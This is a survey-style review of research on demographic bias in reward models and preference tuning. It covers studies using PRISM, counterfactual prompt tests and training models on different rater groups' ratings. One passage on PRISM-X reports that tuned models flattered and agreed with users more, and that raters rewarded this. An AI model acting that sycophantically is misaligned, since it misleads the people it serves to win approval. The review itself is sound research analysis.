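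Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, came closer to measuring whose preferences reward models capture. They used PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from language models. They calculated how often each of nine reward models ranked two responses the same way a participant did, then compared these agreement rates between groups defined by nine characteristics, such as age, religion and ethnicity.

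| Characteristic | Gap between the best- and worst-matched groups, across nine reward models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 points |

One unusual person could change the seemingly alarming results for religion, because PRISM includes only 10 Buddhists, 5 Hindus and 3 Sikhs. The gap between the highest and lowest groups also tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the differences are random. The findings on location and ethnicity are more reliable because most of those groups were larger. However, participants held their own conversations, so a model may have agreed less with one group because its members asked about more contentious subjects.

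In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher on average than those written as a follower of any religion. But because language models wrote them, these answers may reflect stereotypes of what Muslims or Buddhists think. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can also favor harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them to adopt a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix the problem.

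### Repairing a reward model

Li and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps. Their method, FaRM, starts with pairs of these invented answers that a reward model scored very differently. It then adjusts the model to reduce the following penalty:

(1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

The first term pushes the two scores together, and the second keeps the model close to its original version. The developer sets the balance with λ, a number between 0 and 1. The model doesn't change when λ is 1. When λ is 0, it could minimize the penalty by giving every response the same score, which would make the scores useless.

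The researchers applied the method to two small reward models. They measured fairness by averaging the gaps in agreement across all nine characteristics.

| Reward model | Average gap before | Average gap after | Fall in RewardBench scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.0 to 5.6 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 5.5 points | 3.1 points | 5.2 to 11.0 points |

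The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but the Llama model's score on difficult chat questions fell from 84.9 to 73.9 and its safety score from 92.7 to 87.5. Li and colleagues say that agreement rose for groups the models had matched poorly and sometimes fell slightly for groups they had matched well, so the gaps may have shrunk partly because the models served some people worse. They also tried several values of λ and reported the best result on their test data, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

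Neither repaired reward model was used to train an assistant, so it isn't clear whether anyone would get better answers. The method also makes scores more equal without measuring what a poorly matched group wants, whereas training for the worst-off group uses that group's own preferences.

### The same response under a different prompt

A reward model can also give different scores to the same response, depending on whom the prompt mentions. In October 2026, Demir, Shen and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They used only pairs where the difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

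They generated 16 responses to each prompt and scored each one under both versions of the prompt with a Skywork reward model. They kept only responses that didn't contain words such as "she" or "Black", so the text was identical in both cases. On average, a response scored 0.243 points higher when the prompt described a white person, and 0.236 points higher when it described a man. Responses scored higher under the white version in 69.0% of comparisons, and under the male version in 73.8%.

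Most of this bias would have no effect on training because GRPO, the algorithm Demir and colleagues used, compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. If the word "white" adds 0.24 to every response's score, the comparisons stay the same. Some of the score differences that Elle found between prompts in two dialects could cancel out in the same way.

However, the bonus varied between responses. Those written for the white version gained 0.331 from having "white" in the prompt, while those written for the Black version gained 0.153. The average of these figures, about 0.24, is the constant part that cancels out. Half the difference between them, about 0.09, is an extra reward for a response scored under the version of the prompt it was written for. This extra reward, which was about 0.15 for gender, doesn't cancel out, so it can teach an assistant to tailor its answers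 to race or gender even when it should give everyone the same answer.

Demir and colleagues then tested whether the bias carried over to an assistant, which the studies of AAL did not do. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on conversations that mentioned no people, then trained it with the same reward model. It became more helpful, but the gap between groups widened on a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. Its responses also contained more stereotypes, unrequested comments about race or gender, and differences in tone and content, according to three language models used as judges.

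Demir and colleagues tried four ways to limit the bias. According to the judges, the most successful method was the one that swapped words such as "he" and "she" in the responses written for one group, scored both groups' responses under the same prompt, and pushed the two average scores closer together. They found that all four methods slowed the growth of bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none returned the assistant to the more equal treatment it had started with.

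## Harms that come from the base model and survive preference tuning

A reward model's bias may come from its base model as well as from raters. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to output a score, so it may favor some values before any training on preference data. The assistant starts from a base model too. If unequal treatment comes mostly from pretraining, more diverse raters would have to undo an existing bias, which is harder than avoiding a new one.

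### Sixteen models at four stages

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2025) examined how alignment affects the way models write about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. The study first appeared in November 2024 and used two sizes of Meta's original Llama and two of Pythia, a family of open research models. All of these models are now very old. Contextual AI had released four versions of each: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO alone, and one with fine-tuning followed by DPO. The preference data always came from the same three English datasets.

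The researchers measured negative portrayal by giving each model the start of a sentence to complete, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". Their 90,000 prompts combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 ways of stating the identity. A classifier then labeled the regard each continuation showed for the person as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models wrote something negative about gender-diverse people than about people described simply as men, women, boys or girls.

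| Model | Base | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama, 7 billion | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in the smaller Llama, and more than doubled it in the larger Llama. The usual sequence, fine-tuning followed by DPO, widened the gap in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth. Ovalle and colleagues concluded that the result depends heavily on the model DPO starts from. That makes sense because DPO adjusts probabilities relative to its starting model and discourages large departures from it.

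But the table is evidence that the base model doesn't decide everything. The base models' gaps ranged from 3.9 to 14.7 points, while after both steps all four models' gaps were between 13.1 and 15.5. The larger Llama started with by far the smallest gap and ended up close to the rest. Four models are a small sample, but this convergence suggests that the shared training data supplied much of the bias, at least in the Llama models.

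The researchers searched the preference data for terms such as "transgender" and "non binary" and found some likely sources of harm. One dataset, drawn from Reddit, had 1,043 matching examples, including arguments about transgender athletes. Another, from Anthropic, had 250. Some of these contained insults or sexual material intended to teach models to refuse, but one conversation ended with the assistant listing slurs.

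DPO lets a model learn from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Fine-tuning on the same data uses only the chosen response, even if it was merely the less offensive of two bad ones. Ovalle and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning taught models to repeat harmful content, and that DPO then reinforced the behavior. They didn't try to separate the effects of the preference data from those of the base model, so raters' choices may still have contributed.

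In one case, the larger Llama continued a sentence about Gentle, an "out and proud bigender person". The base model wrote that transitioning was slow but important to the couple, while the DPO version wrote that Gentle was "living a lie" and afraid of losing their job. The probability of a negative continuation to this prompt rose from 5% to over 90%. The most common themes in a sample of continuations that had turned sharply negative were social rejection, hardship and sex.

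A story about hardship isn't necessarily prejudiced, since many gender-diverse people do face hardship, and the classifier may not distinguish sympathy from contempt. But transgender and nonbinary participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) called ChatGPT's portrayals of nonbinary people condescending and stereotypical, and complained that they reduced a person's identity to a struggle. That would make the pattern a representational harm even when each story is plausible.

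### Does the reward signal favor stigma?

Ovalle and colleagues examined the reward signal using DPO's log ratio, which is higher the more DPO raised a response's probability. They applied it to 15,600 pairs of statements from WinoQueer, a collection of stigmatizing statements gathered with help from the LGBTQ+ community. In each pair, one statement was about a gender-diverse group and the other made the same claim about cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. For example, one statement was that transgender people are "unfit for professional work", and it was paired with the same claim about cisgender people. If DPO had treated the groups alike, each version would have received the higher reward about half the time.

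In seven of the eight models with DPO, the version about gender-diverse people received the higher reward significantly more often. This rate was lowest in the smaller Pythia, at 57.7% with DPO alone and 50.7% (no different from chance) with fine-tuning before DPO. In the larger Llama, it was 74.4% with DPO alone and 91.5% with fine-tuning before DPO.

These figures show how DPO changed the probabilities, not what they were beforehand. To test whether the starting model's bias carried over, the researchers compared that model's leaning on each pair with the reward's choice. The correlations for the two Llama models were 0.19 and 0.21 with DPO alone, and 0.12 and 0.08 when fine-tuning came first. For Pythia they were close to zero or negative. Even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so the starting model's bias had less influence than the paper's title suggests.

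The test also lacks a matching set of compliments, which would show whether the reward favored stigma in particular. Few people write about what "cisgender people" are like, so DPO might have favored any statement about transgender people over its cisgender counterpart, including a flattering one.

### Harms that no benchmark measures

Companies could easily have missed problems like these. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3 Opus, and found that their developers relied on five benchmarks for bias against social groups. All five covered differences between men and women, but three included no other gender group. Discrim-Eval had a single "non-binary" category, and BBQ had some questions about transgender men and women, though its original paper did not document them. Only Anthropic reported checking preferences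 as well as finished models for bias.

Suppose a developer uses Winogender, a test for stereotypes about men and women in various occupations, on the larger Llama before and after tuning. The test includes no nonbinary people, so how the model treats them can't affect the score. The gap in negative portrayals could grow from 3.9 to 13.1 points while the developer truthfully reports no increase in measured gender bias. Competitors who run the same benchmark to compare results would miss the problem too.

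These findings describe models from 2024, but research on gender bias still has similar gaps. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), many studies of language models still consider only men and women. *ProText* (2026) reports that most gender-bias benchmarks test word prediction or classification, whereas people now ask models to rewrite whole texts. It also reports that two recent models were especially likely to assign the wrong gender when a text gave no explicit clue to gender.

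Adding a group's name to an existing benchmark may not be enough, either. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. When asked directly, every model answered that cisgender and transgender patients should be treated equally. But when the models had to sort words between "cisgender" and "transgender", they usually assigned more of the negative words to "transgender".

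The researchers then had the models choose which of two patients, one cisgender and one transgender, would get a medical appointment. Most models favored cisgender patients for gynecology, though transgender men may need it too, and the OpenAI and Google models favored transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced these differences but did not remove them. Forcing a choice probably exaggerates small preferences, but a clinic with one free slot faces the same choice. A benchmark limited to questions about the models' views would have missed these differences.

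### The same preferences on different base models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide a cleaner test of where bias comes from. They started with ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma, and asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Asking for one word let them score a whole list of possible answers, not just the few a model writes. In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

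To test whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had developed for two broad kinds of value, agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends"). Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed in 27 questions about the worst thing, so the models weren't simply favoring certain words regardless of the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, roughly midway between small and large.

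A second dictionary, of moral words, gave a less convincing result. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as answers for the best thing and as answers for the worst. This looks more like a general tendency to produce those words than a preference for authority.

The ten models also came from different developers who had used different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They used identical preference data and settings so that only the starting model differed. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma version raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama version raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But with about 77,000 preference pairs, the two stopped converging around a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

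Christian and colleagues tried between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs and found that more data helped, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more toward communion than Gemma's, and the gap between Qwen and the other two did not close with that much data. A separate pair of public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

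The Llama and Gemma models at the start of these experiments had already been through alignment at Meta and Google, so the difference could have come from those companies' raters. The researchers checked the versions from before alignment and found the same split. They also compared aligned Llama and Gemma models of many sizes directly, using this score for each word:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

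Here p is the probability that Gemma produces the word and q is the probability that Llama does. The difference between the logarithms shows which model is more likely to produce it. The first part of the formula, the average of p and q, keeps words that are very unlikely in both models from dominating the results. If "Freedom" has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama, its score is about 0.63. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with model size.

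This is strong evidence that identical ratings can produce different reward models, but it isn't evidence that anyone is worse off. The researchers compared two models with each other, not with what any group of people wants, and didn't use either to train an assistant. An assistant trained with a Llama-based reward model might be quicker to advise someone to leave aging parents for a better job, but that would need to be tested.

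### Whose survey answers reward models favor

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle gave seven reward models 493 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used on language models. The reward models scored each possible answer, and a formula turned the scores into percentages that could be compared with the responses of 60 groups of Americans.

The reward models most closely matched the opinions of people in the South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 were also among the closest matches. This pattern is nearly the opposite of that in OpenAI's tuned models, which had best matched liberal, well-educated and well-off Americans. It is closer to the pattern in the base models, which would fit with opinions carrying over from pretraining into the reward models.

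A reward model may also appear to match some groups better than others because of how its scores are converted to percentages. If it gives all the answers similar scores, the formula spreads the percentages almost evenly, and the model will look most like the groups that disagree most among themselves. The seven models were much more alike in which income groups they matched best (a correlation of 0.91) than in which education groups they matched best (0.42). They differed in both their base models and their preference data, so Elle's results can't show which was responsible.

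Elle also tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer stating the person's background. The effect sizes ranged from 0.06 to 0.15, where 0.1 counts as small, and the models often matched a group better without the prompt. On a separate stereotype test, the prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

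### How much could different raters change?

Preference data can shift inherited values, as the experiments with Llama and Gemma show, but only if the preferred and rejected responses express different values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, throughout fine-tuning and preference tuning. Fine-tuning had the largest effect, in line with the earlier comparisons across dialects and countries. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on real conversations with ChatGPT raised the share of neutral responses about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training.

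Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so raters with unusual values would have had little chance to express them.

The researchers then made 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. DPO strongly reinforced the chosen position when the fine-tuned model already leaned that way, but otherwise moved the model only partway toward it. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, changed support on immigration by no more than 2 points in either direction. Weakening its penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model allowed larger shifts.

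More diverse raters could therefore correct an existing skew in some cases, but they would need enough comparisons on the right subjects, responses that really differ, and a training method that lets the model's behavior change enough. The figure of 100,000 pairs is discouraging for anyone planning a small, carefully recruited panel, but it comes from general-purpose data, and correcting a particular bias with targeted comparisons might take far fewer.

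None of these researchers varied who the raters were, so they can't tell how much of any gap raters cause. But their results suggest that developers should involve neglected groups before preference tuning begins. Gender-diverse people could write some of the example responses for fine-tuning and help design a test of whether the portrayals had improved.

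## PRISM and what happens when a narrow sample chooses the model for everyone

To find out whether it matters who the raters are, researchers need preference data that records who gave each rating. Most public datasets don't record this. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked every rating to a detailed profile of the rater, then used the profiles to study what happens when a small or narrow group picks the model that everyone has to use.

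### Who took part

PRISM recruited 1,500 participants through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. They first filled in a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI model should behave. Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and small open models such as Mistral 7B.

Each person was supposed to have six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. As a result, many of the conversations are about subjects like religion, abortion and immigration, where raters are especially likely to disagree.

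The participant opened each conversation with a message, and up to four randomly chosen models responded. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. OpenAI had given the InstructGPT raters detailed instructions, but Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted people's own opinions. They also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, to reduce the influence of length on the ratings.

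For the United States and the United Kingdom, PRISM recruited samples meant to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The initial samples were somewhat skewed, so PRISM dropped some participants to get closer, leaving 230 people in the US sample and 243 in the UK sample. The US sample still had a larger share of white people than the census.

### Seven ways to pick a model

The ideal experiment, according to Kirk and colleagues, would train models on different groups' ratings, such as those of 100 American men, and then measure how well each model served other groups, such as American women. They didn't train any models, but approximated this experiment by having samples of people choose among the 21 finished ones:

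1. Draw a sample of people at random. The same person can come up more than once.
2. Average the sample's ratings of each model's opening responses, and choose the model with the highest average.
3. Imagine that everyone has to use this model. Measure how well it serves a group by averaging that group's own ratings of it.
4. Repeat with new samples to see how much the outcome varies.

Four of the sampling schemes drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample. The other three drew 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers measured the results for the whole population and for three groups that the narrow samples left out: people who weren't men, people who weren't white, and people under 45.

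Each scheme produces a range of outcomes, because different draws can choose different models. To compare these ranges, the researchers used a concept from economics called first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose you set a minimum acceptable average rating, such as 68. Scheme A dominates scheme B if A is at least as likely as B to exceed that minimum, whatever minimum you set. In symbols:

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t

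Here F(t) is the probability that the scheme leads to an average rating of t or lower. The test is demanding because A must do at least as well as B at every threshold. Even if A passes, its advantage may be tiny, and an unlucky draw under A can still be worse than a lucky one under B.

Larger representative samples appeared to do better than smaller ones, since ten people can easily choose a model that most others like less. For the US population as a whole, 100 people from the full sample did better than 100 men. When one group chose the model, people outside it tended to be worse off.

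More troublingly, the samples of 100 white Americans appeared to dominate representative samples of the same size for the population as a whole, but did worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that the all-white panel was better.

### How an average can rise while a minority loses

Suppose, for example, that a population of 100 people includes a minority of 20, and there are two models to choose from.

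| Average rating (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (80 people) | 70 | 75 |
| Minority (20 people) | 70 | 55 |
| Everyone | 70 | 71 |

In a sample drawn only from the majority, model B leads by five points and wins almost every time. In a representative sample, B leads by only one point on average, so a few unusual people can tip the choice to A. If B wins in 60% of representative samples and A in 40%, the average rating across the population is 70.6 with representative samples and 71 with majority-only samples. The average rating among the minority is 61 with representative samples and 55 with majority-only samples.

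Something similar probably happened in the US experiment. A representative sample that included the whole population would choose the model with the highest overall average, so no other sample could do better on that measure. The white-only samples could do better only because a representative sample of 100 often fails to choose that model. White people made up most of the population, and samples of them may have chosen its overall favorite more consistently than mixed samples did.

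This explanation gives little reason to expect a representative panel to protect minorities. In the example, a representative sample helps the minority only when it fails to identify the model with the highest average. A bigger panel would make this mistake less often and so choose B more often. Adding raters from a minority helps if their ratings change which model comes first, but if they are too few to do that, the majority's preference still prevails.

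The overall pattern was similar in the UK sample. The typical participant had seen only about 14 of the 21 models, and the pattern was also similar when the researchers estimated the missing ratings. The average ratings they plotted ranged from roughly 60 to 75 points, so the losses were probably moderate. The samples were small enough that some differences between groups could be due to chance.

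### No model suits everyone

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second measure, how often people rated a model highest when it was among those they saw. Unlike the average rating, this measure isn't skewed if some people give everything high scores and others give everything low ones.

In the US sample, even the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models, but people still usually preferred one of the three randomly chosen alternatives. If they had compared all 21 models, the share could only have been lower. They may still have been happy with the most popular model, since someone who rates it 80 and another model 82 counts as preferring the other one.

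The rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama 2 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings varied with subject matter too. The small open model Zephyr did very well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Some of the regional differences in model rankings are probably noise. When the researchers drew 100 participants at random, almost any of the top ten models could rank well. The results for Africa also can't represent the continent, because the researchers specifically recruited in only one African country, South Africa, which had 88 participants.

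### Different tastes or different questions?

Like the gaps that Li and colleagues found in PRISM, these differences may arise because groups asked different questions rather than because they had different tastes. Groups differed somewhat in what they discussed. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and women and nonbinary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. Responses with a refusal scored about 9 points lower than comparable responses without one, so a group that often raised subjects a model tends to refuse would rate it lower even if the group's tastes were the same as everyone else's.

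Kirk and colleagues say the welfare experiment alone can't separate these two explanations. The cause may not matter much to someone stuck with a model that handles their questions badly, but it affects the remedy. If people want different answers, a developer needs raters with different values, but if they ask different questions, the developer might only need to collect a wider range of prompts.

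Individuals disagreed even when they rated the same text, so different questions can't explain all of their disagreement. In 40 cases, at least two participants rated exactly the same response to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. When one person rated identical text more than once, the average difference was only about 6 points. Eight people gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100. These cases are few, and many are greetings, so they can't show whether the disagreement is related to demographics.

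PRISM has other limits. All participants spoke English and did paid tasks on one website, and they were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. The models date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced them. Choosing among finished models also differs from training a new one. A new model might learn some of a minority's preferences without adopting all of the majority's. Later research found that PRISM's responses were too alike to teach a model some values, so a new model might also fail to learn a preference that the experiment could detect.

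### The same problem with newer models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* shows that groups still rank newer models differently. For the study, researchers at Prolific had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models from around 2025. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those 55 and over, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. A young panel would therefore tend to choose a model that older people like less, but the researchers didn't measure how much worse off older people would be.

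Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, came closer to repeating the welfare experiment. They used votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models, and divided the voters into four groups by the language of their prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single choice for voters overall, but it did noticeably worse with some language groups than with others.

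The researchers then looked for a lottery that would assign each user one of several models at random. They chose the probabilities that maximized the lottery's lowest win rate against any rival model in any language group. That figure can't exceed 50%, because a lottery can only tie with itself. The resulting lottery divided users among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, lotteries of this kind improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly reduced it in the best-served ones. The researchers found the same trade-off between ethnic groups in the Prolific data.

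This supports the central lesson of PRISM, that the best model on average can serve a minority poorly even when everyone gets to vote. But a lottery is a rather crude remedy, because a Polish speaker could draw a model that mainly suits Chinese speakers. When a developer can tell which language someone is using, it would probably be better to give them the model that other speakers of that language prefer.

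### Training on PRISM's ratings

Two research teams have trained models on PRISM's ratings, though neither fully ran the ideal experiment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, to pick 145 PRISM participants who resembled US adults on seven characteristics, including religion and education. The team used DPO to train one Llama model on this panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 participants.

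In the test, the models answered 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had helped to create. GPT-5.2 judged which responses followed the principles best. It rated the model trained on the panel higher than the one trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, although the panel had supplied only a tenth as much data. The panel's model also beat one trained on PRISM's own US sample 57.6% of the time.

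This suggests that who the raters are can matter more than how many there are. However, Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, and the PRISM experiment shows how much the result can depend on who happens to be in a sample of that size. They matched American demographics using participants from many countries, so only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US recruitment. They also used a language model to judge how well responses followed a shared set of principles, so they can't say whether any particular group would be better served.

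*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did ask people themselves, bringing back 530 of the original participants in September 2025 to talk with several models without knowing which was which. One was Meta's standard Llama 3.1 assistant with 8 billion parameters, and another was the same assistant further trained with DPO on ratings from across PRISM. Participants rated the second model 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale. A version that also learned each person's preferences scored only about 1.5 points higher still.

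This result is encouraging, because combining the preferences of people who disagree could have produced a model that suited nobody. But the study had no model trained on a narrow sample for comparison, so the improvement might have come from extra training rather than from the diversity of the raters. The main results are also averages across all participants, which could hide a loss for a minority, as the average did with the white-only samples.

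The study also suggests that high ratings may not mean good service. Both models trained on PRISM gave longer answers, and adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of the one trained on pooled ratings. Both also flattered and agreed with people more, according to a language model that scored the conversations, and participants tended to rate this behavior higher. A group could therefore rate a model highly partly because it flatters and agrees with them.

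## Training the same models on different groups' ratings

The two teams that trained models on PRISM mixed people of different backgrounds in each training set, so they couldn't tell whether women's ratings would produce a different model from men's. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by training separate copies of the same models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants.

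The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five exchanges from a pool of 1,761, all related to gender. Many of the prompts came from collections meant to provoke harmful answers, and one asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers generated the responses with Wizard-Vicuna, an "uncensored" model with 7 billion parameters, so that participants would see bad answers as well as good ones. To vary the answers further, they sometimes told the model to respond as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

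Participants used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that each response was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive or helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings for each quality, or 27,375 in all. Each exchange had about three raters on average, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases.

### How the groups rated

Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. The regression results in the supplement show that these figures are changes in odds, not differences in average ratings. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, so if 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35% of otherwise similar men would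 agree.

The last column of the table makes the same conversion for the other significant differences.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio | Share of the first group agreeing if 40% of the second group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 46% |
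| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 28% |

These differences are moderate and appear on only some qualities. Men and women gave similar ratings for emotional awareness, and Black and White participants gave similar ratings for toxicity. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any quality.

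### What the models learned

The researchers used DPO to fine-tune uncensored versions of seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' responses.

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
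| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

GPT-4o mini scored each response 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means it rated about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware. It scored toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and lowered toxicity by 0.242. The gap in emotional awareness between the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half the size of that increase, and the gap in toxicity between the models trained on women's and men's ratings was about a seventh the size of that reduction.

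All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers combined the results from the seven models. They were also specific to the quality the group had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness. This is fairly good evidence that changing the raters can change a model, which the comparisons of finished models couldn't show.

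The main weakness is that each comparison rests on little data. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five exchanges, so the White and Black models probably learned from no more than 690 ratings each. The two groups also probably rated mostly different exchanges. If White participants happened to get more exchanges that taught emotional awareness well, all seven models would have benefited when trained on their ratings, so the agreement among models can't rule out this explanation. Repeating the experiment with new samples of raters would test it. Two of the seven models also did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so their results are weak evidence of how a capable assistant would respond to the same training.

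Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings learned from women who often disagreed, so it would be wrong to treat it as the model that women want.

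### Why did generous raters produce lower scores?

Black and conservative participants were more likely to call a response emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for emotional awareness. These findings are compatible because DPO trains a model on which of two responses got the higher rating, not on how high the ratings were. Suppose a strict rater gives a cold response 1 and a warm response 3, while a generous rater gives them 3 and 5. Both prefer the warm response, so their ratings train the model in the same way, and generosity alone shouldn't make it more or less emotionally aware.

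Generous rating can affect the trained model if it blurs the contrast between responses. A rater who gives both responses a 5 has expressed no preference, and one who sees real concern in the blunter response may rate it higher. A generous group's ratings could then push the model less strongly toward responses that GPT-4o mini classifies as emotionally aware.

GPT-4o mini's standard for emotional awareness may also explain some of the difference in scores. If it is closer to that of White and liberal raters, models trained on their ratings will score higher even if every model learned its raters' standard equally well. This is a reasonable worry because Santurkar and colleagues found a liberal leaning in OpenAI's earlier tuned models. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's scores against those of two human experts and found that the model agreed with the experts 85% of the time. But the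 check covered only 50 responses, and two experts can't represent the groups whose standards are in question.

Ali and colleagues also cite research suggesting that Black Americans pay closer attention to emotional nuance in AI responses. If so, the model trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned something valuable that GPT-4o mini missed.

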